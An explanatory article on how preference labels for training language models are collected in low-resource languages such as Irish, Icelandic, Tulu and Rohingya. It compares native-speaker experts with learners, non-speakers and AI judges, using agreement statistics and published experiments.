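# Collecting preference data in low-resource languages: can non-experts or AI judges replace native-speaker experts?

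## Preference labels and who is qualified to give them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge prefers, or that the judge considers them tied. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them first to predict text and later on these labels. Predicting text teaches a model to write, but not which of its possible responses would help the person asking. Preference labels are one of the main ways to teach that.

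Preference data depends on judges who can tell the better response from the worse. Such judges are easy to find for English. In languages with few native speakers, or few who have the time and training for the work, developers have turned to people who learned the language later, to other AI models, or to data translated from English. It is still unclear how closely these sources match native-speaker experts, who are the reference standard. A native-speaker expert here is a native speaker who has also been trained in the judging task or has passed a screening for it.

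### From a label to a changed model

Take one case. An Irish speaker gets a text from a friend: the hospital in Waterford is sending her mother home, and she is setting off there in a hurry. The speaker asks a chatbot for a short reply in Irish that shares the friend's relief, tells her to slow down and promises to meet her in Waterford. The model writes two replies, A and B, and both do what the user asked. A native-speaker expert reads them side by side and picks B. (This is pairwise judging. In pointwise judging the expert would score each reply alone.)

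Developers need tens of thousands of preference labels. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and asked them to rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking nine responses produces labels for 36 pairs.

The labels then train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to the judges' choices:

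P(judge prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge picks B; equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score replies that no person has read. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards replies that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the output of a model trained this way to that of GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size.

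A shorter route leaves out the separate reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the practical motive, which is that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can spoil everything downstream. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the labels themselves. For the pair above it minimises

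loss = −log σ( β·log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β·log(π(A)/π₀(A)) )

Here π(B) is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply B, π₀(B) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At first the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ(0) is 50%, meaning neither reply is favored. Each training step then makes B more likely and A less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks A above B. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of B and halving that of A raises the result from 50% to about 53%.

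Neither formula has a term for the judge, so if the judge had picked A, the same arithmetic would have pushed the model towards A. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of labels, but the model learns errors that judges consistently make in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. More than 96% of their data was in English.

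### What the judge has to notice

An English labeller who compares two English replies mostly considers whether they are correct and helpful. In many other languages a model may not write well, so the judge must also assess grammar, naturalness, register (the degree of formality that suits the situation) and local knowledge. The two replies to the Irish speaker might differ as follows.

| Aspect | Reply A | Reply B | The difference |
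|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | *Is iontach an faoiseamh í sin* | *Is iontach an faoiseamh é sin* | "That is a wonderful relief." The noun is masculine and needs *é*. |
| Naturalness | *Moilligh síos* | *Maolaigh ar do luas* | A copies the English "slow down" word for word. B is the traditional phrase. |
| Register | *Is mise, le meas* | *Slán* | A signs off like a formal letter. B says "bye". |
| Local knowledge | *Áth an Uisce* | *Port Láirge* | A translates "Waterford" literally. B is the city's Irish name. |

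(The sentence in the first row comes from a grammar test in *Qomhrá* (2026), by McInerney, Tran and colleagues, who built a bilingual Irish and English model.)

A rater with half-remembered school Irish and a dictionary can confirm that both replies share the relief, urge the friend to slow down and promise a meeting, so she gets correctness and helpfulness right. But she is likely to miss the grammar mistake, which is one vowel in a pronoun, and the unnatural phrases make sense to her when she translates them word by word. *Moill* means "delay" and *síos* means "downwards", which together suggest "slow down". "I am, with respect" sounds courteous. A ford of water is recognisably Waterford, while she has to look up *Port Láirge*. She may well prefer A because of the features that make it worse. Wording that is understandable but shows the marks of translation from another language is called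 translationese. A reader who is translating in her head is badly placed to object to it.

Native speakers can notice when text sounds unnatural even if its vocabulary and grammar are mostly right. Devadiga and Chopra (2026), in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, wrote long prompts to get chatbots to write in Tulu, a language of southern India with over 2 million speakers and almost no digital text. Three native speakers rated 150 responses on a five-point scale. The best set-up averaged 4.4 for vocabulary and 4.3 for grammar but only 3.6 for fluency, and the output still sounded "translated". The raters also made a distinction that would be hard to write down as a rule. They usually accepted loanwords for things like computers but consistently rejected *naanu*, the word for "I" in neighbouring Kannada, where Tulu has its own *yān*.

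A response can be written in faultless language and still get local knowledge wrong. Serene Joshua, a research assistant at Carnegie India, gave an example in the *Indian Express* in November 2026: a Tamil chatbot, asked for nutritious foods, recommends asparagus in perfect Tamil to someone whose market sells drumsticks, the pods of a local tree. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project covering 47 language varieties, splits native-like quality into fluency, tone, localized tone and localized factuality, and describes every grade from 1 to 5 for each. Explaining basic local knowledge to locals is one of the faults that earns the lowest grade for localized factuality, and a rater could not detect it with a dictionary.

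A judge can be good on one aspect and poor on another, which a single overall score would hide. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) studied Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. AI models' scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.46 for grammar but at 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir itself, which is too weak to distinguish from no correlation.

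### Three kinds of qualification

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Joshua points out that Bhojpuri is low-resource despite its very large number of speakers. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveyed how they apply it and found that they cite political and financial history, human and digital resources, existing data and technology, and whether a community has any say in what developers build for it. McInerney and colleagues had around 2.4 billion characters of mostly web-crawled Irish to train on, but they class Irish as low-resource mainly because it lacks freely licensed labelled data, which people have to make by hand.

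Which people? "Expert" and "non-expert" run together three qualifications that come apart.

Most projects first look for native command of the language. They distinguish L1 speakers, who acquired it as a first language, from L2 speakers, who learned it later. Projects check this in different ways. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in AI output, recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned and could show proficiency in both English and the local language. Whitehouse and colleagues required a fluency certificate from one group of annotators and interviewed the other group in the language for half an hour.

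Native speakers still need training in the labelling task. Without it, two speakers may disagree about whether a fluent but evasive answer should beat a clumsy but useful one. The MENLO annotators took practice tests and had to retrain if they scored below 80%. The tests used English examples, which shows that this skill is separable from command of the target language. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, reports that novices' labels vary more and that feedback and worked examples make them more consistent.

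Annotators may also need subject knowledge. James notes that domain experts are often essential for legal text. Similarly, a native Irish speaker with no medical background can tell that advice about a drug is well written, but not whether the dose is safe. A doctor who knows no Irish could check the dose from a decent translation. So a substitute for the expert usually has some of the qualifications. A careful L2 speaker who teaches law may have two of the three, while a native speaker chosen at random may have only one.

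The number of people qualified to label preferences depends heavily on how much native command of the language a project requires. The Irish census asks people whether they can speak Irish, how well, and how often. The results below are from *Education and Irish Language* (2023), a chapter of the 2022 census results from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO).

| Who counts as an Irish speaker | People |
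|---|---|
| Says they can speak Irish | 1,873,997 |
| Says they speak it well or very well (42%) | about 787,000 |
| Says they speak it very well (10%) | about 187,000 |
| Speaks it daily outside the education system | 71,968 |

The top row, people who can speak Irish, has 26 times as many people as the bottom row. Many of them would be no use as judges, because 472,887 never speak Irish and another 553,965 speak it only within education, according to the CSO's *Census 2022 Profile 8 The Irish Language and Education* (2023).

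McInerney and colleagues use the census count of 71,968 daily speakers to estimate the number of L1 Irish speakers, since no direct count exists. The estimate is rough because some daily speakers learned Irish as adults, and some people raised in Irish now live where nobody around them speaks it. The census also counts everyone from the age of three, and Irish has three main dialects, so a project that wants adult judges for one dialect draws on a much smaller pool. These figures don't show how many speakers have task training or subject knowledge, or would take the job, which projects recruiting native speakers need to know first. The L2 pool is attractive because it is larger, and McInerney and colleagues included an L2 judge for that reason.

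### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a substitute will do, researchers compare its labels with an expert's. The obvious measure is the percentage of pairs on which the two agree, and it flatters everyone, because two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Chance-corrected agreement removes that share. The commonest version for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

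Kappa measures how much two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is less agreement than chance. Suppose an expert and a learner label 100 pairs of responses and agree on 80. If each picks the first response half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

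Kappa's correction for chance depends on how the verdicts are spread. If two judges each pick the first response 90 times in 100, they could agree on 80 pairs, all of them cases where both chose the first. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11, so the 80% agreement is no evidence of shared judgement. If ties are allowed and the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 80% gives a kappa of 0.7.

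Two measures related to kappa are common in this literature. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated by dividing observed disagreement by expected disagreement and subtracting the result from 1. In the first example, this gives 1 − 0.20/0.50, again 0.6. James attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility, since it can handle any number of judges, items that some judges skipped, and rating scales on which 4 versus 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

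Native speakers also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers, who worked almost wholly in English, agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. The three Tulu speakers reached a kappa of 0.81 on grammar, but only 0.61 on cultural fit, 0.59 on register and 0.58 on fluency. They had helped write the grammar notes used in the prompts, which may have brought their grammar ratings closer together. Native speakers thus agreed least on the aspects that seem to most require native command of the language.

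Better procedure can reduce some of that disagreement. In MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues report an alpha of 0.84 across 47 language varieties, and 0.82 for fluency, compared with 0.54 for Pariksha, an earlier dataset in ten languages. The two projects used different scales and questions, and the MENLO team screened out unreliable annotators, so the gap cannot be attributed to rubrics alone. It does suggest that native speakers can agree more than labels from untrained speakers indicate. Disagreement that remains after training is not necessarily error, since people from different regions or generations may want different things from a reply.

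A substitute's agreement with an expert should be judged against how often two experts agree with each other. Agreeing with an expert on 72% of pairs is close to the ceiling if two experts agree on only 73%, but poor if they agree on 95%. Agreement among substitutes is much weaker evidence of quality. James separates reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is measuring the right thing. Two learners who both overlook the wrong pronoun in reply A are consistent, but their labels don't account for the error. Only expert labels can reveal such shared errors, though a small expert sample can sometimes be enough to correct an estimate built on many substitute labels.

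### The available substitutes

A substitute label is a preference label from any source other than a native-speaker expert. Learners (L2 speakers) read both responses and judge them using what they know of the language. Non-speakers rely on aids such as dictionaries, grammars and translations. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare responses, a practice often called LLM-as-a-judge. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) observes that this practice is most tempting where expert annotators are scarce. AI-assisted people, whether or not they speak the language, make the judgment themselves after seeing an AI's translation, explanation or suggested answer. Translated or synthetic pairs come already labelled. Developers either carry the label over from English or, as McInerney and colleagues did for Irish, tell a model to write one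 good response and one deliberately bad one. Preference data from any of these sources is called expert-free when no native-speaker expert judges the individual pairs.

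## Field reports on recruiting native speakers

### Forty volunteers in Iceland

Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in the development of GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, according to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*. Iceland's president and ministers met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in spring 2022. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, then recruited 40 volunteers, who spent a few weeks training the model to write better Icelandic.

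In the task described in OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, GPT-4 answered a prompt four times, and a volunteer chose the best answer and edited it into an ideal one. Each choice gives three preference labels, because the chosen answer was preferred to each of the other three. The edit also shows what was still wrong with the chosen answer, which the labels don't record.

After one round of this training, the model still made mistakes. When asked whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in prams, it correctly answered yes but wrote *fersk hrein vindur* for "fresh clean wind", using feminine adjectives with a masculine noun. A learner could easily miss this error, like the wrong pronoun in the Irish reply.

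OpenAI reports that the method produces results with just 100 examples, whereas Miðeind's earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had given disappointing results. The comparison is weak, because GPT-4 was much better at Icelandic than earlier models even before the volunteers started. Neither account gives the number of comparisons, how Miðeind screened the volunteers, how often they agreed, or a test score from before and after. The project does show that a country of roughly 370,000 people could find 40 willing judges. But Iceland also had a president promoting the work and a national language technology programme to build on, and few small languages have either.

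### Indonesian annotators and French volunteers

Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, so native speakers are easy to find, but there was no preference data written and judged by them. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues created *INDOPREF* (2025) to supply some. Native speakers prepared 522 prompts in ten categories, from safety to creative writing, and five language models answered them. Two separate groups of native annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and also picked a favourite. Five answers make ten possible pairs per prompt, or 5,220 in total, and the finished dataset contains 4,099 pairs.

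The two groups' ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. But two people who each rate both answers a 5 agree perfectly on ratings and may still prefer different answers. Alpha also tends to be higher when answers vary a lot in quality, because that raises the disagreement expected by chance, and the models here ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

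Wiyono and colleagues also tested twelve AI models as judges. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the answer that the annotators preferred in 74% of pairs, and no model got above 61% on translation prompts. It's hard to know how far short 74% falls without knowing how often the two groups of annotators preferred the same answer. InstructGPT's labellers, working in English, agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

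The French government lets anyone vote on language models' answers through its website compar:IA, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe in *compar:IA* (2026). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The site opened in October 2024 and had drawn more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

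Visitors need no account, so voting is easy, but the team knows almost nothing about the voters. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a vote from someone learning French counts the same as a native speaker's. Termignon and colleagues warn that some people may vote for the longer or better formatted answer without reading both carefully. They can't check this by comparing voters, because visitors write their own prompts and nobody else judges the same pair of answers. The terms of use for answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, allow analysis but not training.

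| | Icelandic project | IndoPref | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40 | Two groups, size not given | Over 300,000 visitors; number of voters not given |
| Screening | Not described | Native speakers; no test described | None |
| Judgements | Number not given | 4,099 pairs | Over 250,000 votes |
| Pay | None | Not given | None |
| Agreement | Not given | Alpha of 0.965 and 0.862, on ratings | None; one voter per pair |

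The compar:IA team is now adapting the site for other European languages, starting with Danish. It wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language, but by February 2026 the site had received only 1,240 prompts in Danish. Reaching that goal would be harder for a language with very few speakers. At the French rate of votes per visitor, 20,000 votes would take about 24,000 visitors, a third of the number of people who speak Irish daily outside the education system.

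A short campaign may do better than a permanent website. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a Basque arena that ran for 14 days and attracted about 1,680 people, who cast 12,890 votes, nearly eight each. Any Basque speaker could take part after registering their education and proficiency. Most had a university degree and described their Basque as high-level or native. That category mixes good learners with native speakers, and nobody tested their claims. Still, registration lets researchers separate the votes by reported proficiency, which the French site doesn't.

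### Languages that crowdwork platforms do not reach

Recruiting is quick when speakers of the language are already on a crowdwork platform, a website that pays people for small online tasks. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) recruited 480 native speakers through Prolific, 40 in each of 12 languages. The researchers replaced 39 people because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or implausible response times.

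*AfriHate* (2025), a hate-speech dataset, reports that annotators for African languages are unavailable on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The team trained native speakers itself and recruited another native speaker in each language to control quality.

That kind of recruiting takes a lot of organisation. *AfriGuard* (2026) labelled prompts in African languages as safe or unsafe, with three native speakers and a coordinator for each language. It lists 30 annotators, 10 coordinators, 3 people who worked above the annotators and 2 administrators, which is one other worker for every two annotators. The project found its annotators and coordinators through an African AI community, favoured people with a background in linguistics, annotation or translation, and gave the annotators trial tasks before they started.

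When agreement in a language was low, *AfriGuard* told the annotators and asked them to review their labels, without pointing to particular items. The annotators couldn't simply switch to the majority's answer, so the review may have caught real mistakes. But the resulting agreement isn't comparable with agreement between people who labelled once without feedback.

Volunteers for small languages also drop out. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) reports on a project to record speech in a Quechua variety from Peru. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 finished the campaign, despite certificates and vouchers. The dropout rate may be different for judging chatbot answers, but it would still be unwise to plan a labelling project around the number of sign-ups.

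A shortage of native speakers can limit a team's choice of judges or leave it with none. *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (2025) needed people to rate how far the meaning of an Irish compound follows from its parts. Native speakers were few, lived mostly in rural areas and lacked the linguistic training. The project had three annotators, two at C2, the top level of the European scale for language learners, and one at B2, two levels lower. The paper describes one of the C2 speakers as comparable to a native speaker. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) cites a 2024 translation team that couldn't check its own output in Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese because none of its members spoke them.

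### Pay and hidden AI use

The pay that platforms advertise depends heavily on the country and the worker's profession. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, offers up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, up to $12.50 for Swahili in Tanzania and up to $180 for doctors in the United States. These figures come from an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, as summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

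These rates are maximums, and people may earn far less. One company promised €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, which relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. In the same article, workers on LinkedIn reported rates as low as about €3. Small data tasks in Brazil pay under $2 an hour on average, according to *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026). All of these languages have many speakers, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of hiring someone from a pool of a few thousand.

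Higher pay might attract speakers who have the time, but it can't quickly increase the number of people with two rare qualifications. Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI laboratories, says it pays an average of $111 an hour, and its chief executive told *Fast Company* that demand is still three to four times what it can supply. A project that needs doctors who are also native speakers of a small language must recruit from a much smaller group.

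A platform can also stop operating in a whole country. Infobae reports that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Researchers who had relied on it for native speakers there would have had to start recruiting again.

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, so developers have an obvious reason to try them. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 create data for 30 languages, with false statements marked in long answers, for about $77 per language. They then hired bilingual graduates through Prolific at $14 an hour to do the marking by hand. This cost $4,581 in total, and finding people who could do it properly took a long time. Agreement on the type of error was less than 80%, both among the human annotators and between them and GPT-4. But the team had to leave out languages such as Amharic,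 Aymara and Hausa, for which human labellers are also hard to hire, because the best models of the time wrote them too badly.

Annotators paid by the task can paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The dataset then records an AI judge's preference as a native speaker's, and in a low-resource language that judge is probably a poor one. High agreement between annotators wouldn't expose this, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will agree very well. Attention checks can catch careless people, but a chatbot that follows instructions would pass them.

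Wiyono and colleagues describe no safeguard against hidden AI use in their Indonesian project, and neither do the two Icelandic accounts. The Icelandic volunteers, though, were unpaid and working to save their language, so they had little reason to cheat. A coordinator who speaks the language, like those at *AfriGuard*, could ask annotators to explain a few of their choices aloud, since someone who had relied on a chatbot might struggle to say why one phrase sounded wrong.

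### Rohingya and the limits of money

The Rohingya are a mostly stateless people from western Myanmar, and persecution has driven most of them out of their homeland. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language in emergencies, says 900,000 people are seeking safety around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, by Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues at CLEAR Global, describes the problems of building voice technology for the Rohingya. Someone collecting preference labels would meet most of the same problems.

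The first obstacle is choosing a script. Between 1.8 and 2.8 million people speak Rohingya, and a proposal submitted to Unicode, the body that standardises characters for computers, lists four scripts for it: Burmese, Arabic, a Latin-based one and Hanifi, which was made for the language. A developer who shows judges two written answers has to choose one script, which excludes every speaker who can't read it.

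Requiring judges to read the language could exclude nearly all of its native speakers. For *Milwaukee Has Become Proving Ground to Save Rohingya Language* (2026), Kiefer visited a Rohingya community centre in Milwaukee where almost everybody spoke Rohingya but hardly anyone could easily read a sentence of it. The classroom whiteboards and food-giveaway flyers had no Rohingya on them. However well a developer paid, the centre could supply almost no judges of written answers.

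Playing the answers aloud would let people judge them without reading. But a recording has an accent, so the developer must decide which variety of Rohingya the voice speaks, and judges may mark down a good answer because the accent differs from their own. Kemp and colleagues also ask whether voice systems work for women as well as men. A project that recruits mainly men because they are easier to reach can't answer that question from its labels.

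It can also be unclear what counts as a mistake. Kemp and colleagues ask what a correct transcription is when spellings legitimately differ, and where a standard should come from when none exists. Preference labels have the same problem. Two careful native speakers might choose different answers because each prefers the spelling they know, and more training would help only after someone had decided which spellings to accept.

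Kemp and colleagues leave open who should make such decisions. In Milwaukee, the centre's founders, a linguist from Dallas and an international network of Rohingya scholars are trying to work out how to preserve a language that people rarely write down. They would be obvious people to hire as expert judges, but they are also unusual. Mohamed Anwar, one of the founders, has an undergraduate degree, which was rare for a Rohingya student of his generation. A scholar may prefer a careful, formal answer that a refugee asking about a clinic finds hard to follow. Being a native speaker trained in the task doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for the whole community which answer is better. Consulting more people would help, but Kemp and colleagues point out that a community's time is limited too, and ask where it is best spent.

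### What these reports can establish

Field reports are good evidence of how much recruiting native speakers costs and how difficult it is, but much weaker evidence that the expense was necessary. That depends on what cheaper labellers would have chosen, and none of the accounts from Iceland, Indonesia or France describes asking language learners to judge the same answers and comparing their choices with those of native speakers.

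In one of the Icelandic examples, GPT-3 made up an Icelandic name for Donald Duck. Anyone with a search engine could have found that he is called Andrés Önd, so a non-speaker might have labelled that answer correctly. Judging the adjectives in *fersk hrein vindur*, however, requires knowing Icelandic grammar. Learners could have replaced many of the volunteers if most of the choices were like the first case, but probably not if most were like the second, and OpenAI doesn't report how many were of each kind.

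*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators, counts annotators as native speakers if a paper says they are or if it reports an ethnicity that matches the language. The second criterion can include people who barely speak the language.

The published cases probably also make recruiting look easier than it is. A team that looks for native speakers and finds none has no dataset to describe, so it rarely publishes. The Irish and Spanish-language cases were published because those teams had something else to report. Companies may know much more about failed searches, but Dias writes that big technology firms usually don't disclose which data-work companies they use, and that workers often have to sign agreements not to discuss the job.

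## Experiments with language learners and non-speakers as labellers

In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested whether learners would make the same choices as native speakers. They gave the same questions to 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian and to three native speakers of each language.

Each task had 120 questions per language, taken from published datasets with answer keys. In the sentiment task, people decided whether a text such as a film or hotel review was positive or negative. In the inference task, they read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In other tasks, they marked the names in a text or found the answer to a question in a paragraph. Half the learners could use a dictionary. The other half saw a Google translation beside the text and could use no other aid.

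| Labeller | Right out of 10 | Minutes for 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 4.1 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 6.9 |
| Learners with a machine translation | 7.31 | 6.5 |

Learners of English did better with translations (7.84 against 7.21), while learners of Korean and Indonesian did better with dictionaries (7.77 against 7.11, and 8.14 against 7.05). Yoo and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the machine translation. Everyone given translations in the inference task complained that the translations were wrong and hindered them. Machine translation has improved since 2022, but it is still likely to be weakest in the languages where substitute labellers are most needed.

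The experiment also compared basic learners (A1–A2 on the European scale), intermediate ones (B1–B2) and advanced ones (C1–C2). These are their scores out of 10:

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Inference | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Names | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Reading | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

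Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, and leaving out the basic group raised the learners' average from 7.48 to 7.66. Each learner figure comes from only six people, so reversals, such as the basic group beating the advanced group at inference, may be due to chance.

Beginners tended to fail on the harder questions, while the other two groups did about as well on them as on the easier ones. But a question counted as hard if it had long sentences, varied vocabulary and many conjunctions. Both Irish ways of telling a friend to slow down would count as very easy, yet a learner may well miss the difference between them.

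### What a majority vote removes

A project can try to compensate for weaker labellers by asking several of them about each item and taking the majority answer. Suppose three labellers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%, so the majority is right on 84%. With five such labellers, the majority is right on 90%. Voting lowers accuracy if labellers are usually wrong. If three labellers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

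The gain from majority voting shrinks when labellers share a blind spot. Suppose all three labellers pick the worse answer on one pair in five because they miss something that matters, such as a phrase copied from English. If each is right on 93.75% of the remaining pairs, each is still right on 75% overall. However, the majority is right on only 79% of pairs, and adding more learners with the same blind spot cannot raise that above 80%. Any two of these labellers would agree on 91% of pairs, compared with 63% for the independent ones, so the dataset with errors that extra votes cannot correct would look more reliable.

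In the experiment itself, majority voting made learners' labels nearly as accurate as native speakers'. Yoo and colleagues report that, averaged over tasks and languages, the majority of native speakers was wrong on 19 of 120 questions and the majority of learners on 21.5. The learners' figure pools those who used dictionaries with those who used translations, so it reflects six learners per question, compared with three native speakers. With three learners per question, the majority was wrong on an average of 22.2 questions with dictionaries and 22.9 with translations.

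Native speakers were more accurate on some tasks and learners on others. In Korean inference, the native speakers' majority vote was wrong 38 times and the learners' 21 times. In Indonesian inference, the native speakers' majority vote was wrong 10 times and the learners' 28 times.

The sentiment task is the most similar to preference labelling because people choose between two options. The table shows mistakes per 120 questions, averaged over the three languages. Its middle column shows the result of applying the arithmetic above to each group's accuracy.

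| | One person alone | Vote of three, if mistakes were independent | Vote of three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Learners | 25 | 13 | 18 |

Three learners voting made more mistakes than one native speaker working alone and took nearly ten times as many minutes in total. Voting reduced mistakes in both groups less than it would have if the mistakes were independent, so people in the same group must often have been wrong on the same questions.

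Many of the native speakers' shared mistakes may not be real mistakes. Yoo and colleagues attribute most of the wrongly labelled reviews to unreliable answer keys. The Korean key, for example, came from reviewers' star ratings, which a review's text doesn't always reveal. Such faults add errors to both groups' totals, which makes learners look relatively closer to native speakers.

Other shared mistakes clearly came from the learners. One Korean review said that the story was difficult but worth watching, with no full stop between the two halves. Native speakers labelled it positive, but learners labelled it negative. The machine translation was "Story is difficult to see". An Indonesian reading question used a phrase for "religion" that literally means "teachings believed by". The native speakers all found the answer, but the learners didn't. Such cases were rare, and no task had more than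 three questions that every learner got wrong.

In the same project, Yoo and colleagues simulated how training on learners' labels affects classifiers. They measured how often learners gave each wrong label, generated labels with the same error rates for 10,000 examples, and trained classifiers on them. These classifiers reached 94% of the performance of classifiers trained on the original labels. But the simulated errors were random, so the simulation is weak evidence about what happens when learners consistently mislabel certain kinds of sentences.

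### Marking names in an unknown language

Some labelling doesn't require knowing the language. Tsygankova, Marini and colleagues (2020), in *Building Low-Resource NER Models Using Non-Speaker Annotations*, asked people with no prior exposure to the language to mark the names of people, places and organisations in Indonesian, Russian or Hindi text. They had an hour of instruction and two and a half hours to do the work. Thirty people took part in all, including fluent speakers who did the same job for comparison. The scores below are F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a labeller misses names or marks words that aren't names.

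| Language | Fluent speakers | Non-speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 78.0 | 57.7 |
| Russian | 68.1 | 50.9 |
| Hindi | 82.9 | 42.8 |

The non-speakers relied on clues that need no vocabulary. In Indonesian and Russian, more than 90% of the words they marked had a capital letter. Hindi has no capitals, but software had respelled the text in Latin letters, which made names such as *paakistaan* recognisable. Even so, they found only a third of the Hindi names, mostly countries and famous Western names. They improved with practice, and their average score in Hindi rose from 24.5 in the first half hour to 41.8 in the last.

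In *Named Entity Recognition with Partially Annotated Training Data* (2019), two non-speakers similarly labelled a Bengali dataset in about five hours. They could do this because many of the names were foreign and stood out from the Bengali words.

Incomplete labels like these can still be useful. In all three languages, models that Tsygankova and colleagues trained on non-speakers' labels matched or beat models trained on English data and then applied to the new language. But the researchers thought non-speakers were unlikely to produce usable labels for inference, which was also the learners' weakest task in the later experiment.

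### From right answers to better wording

A labeller can mark a review as positive or Pakistan as a country if she can work out what the text means, and a dictionary or translation helps her do that. But the two Irish replies to the friend in Waterford differ mostly in wording, and a translation hides much of that difference.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports a blind experiment in which non-experts rated human and machine translations as equally good, while professional translators saw a difference. In the same project, raters who judged fluency without seeing the source text preferred the human translations more strongly than raters who could see it. One explanation is that people forgive awkward wording when they already know what it is supposed to mean. If so, language learners who see a translation beside each response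 may be too forgiving of awkward wording as well.

Naturalness ratings also have no firm correct answer. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian annotators rated the fluency of AI-written dialogues from 0 to 3, with a kappa of only 0.32. Their comments were more alike than this suggests. They complained of an overly formal tone, expressions that felt translated from English, and phrasing typical of a B2 speaker. If a learner's ratings differed from one Estonian's, it would be hard to tell whether the learner lacked skill or merely disagreed, as Estonians do with each other.

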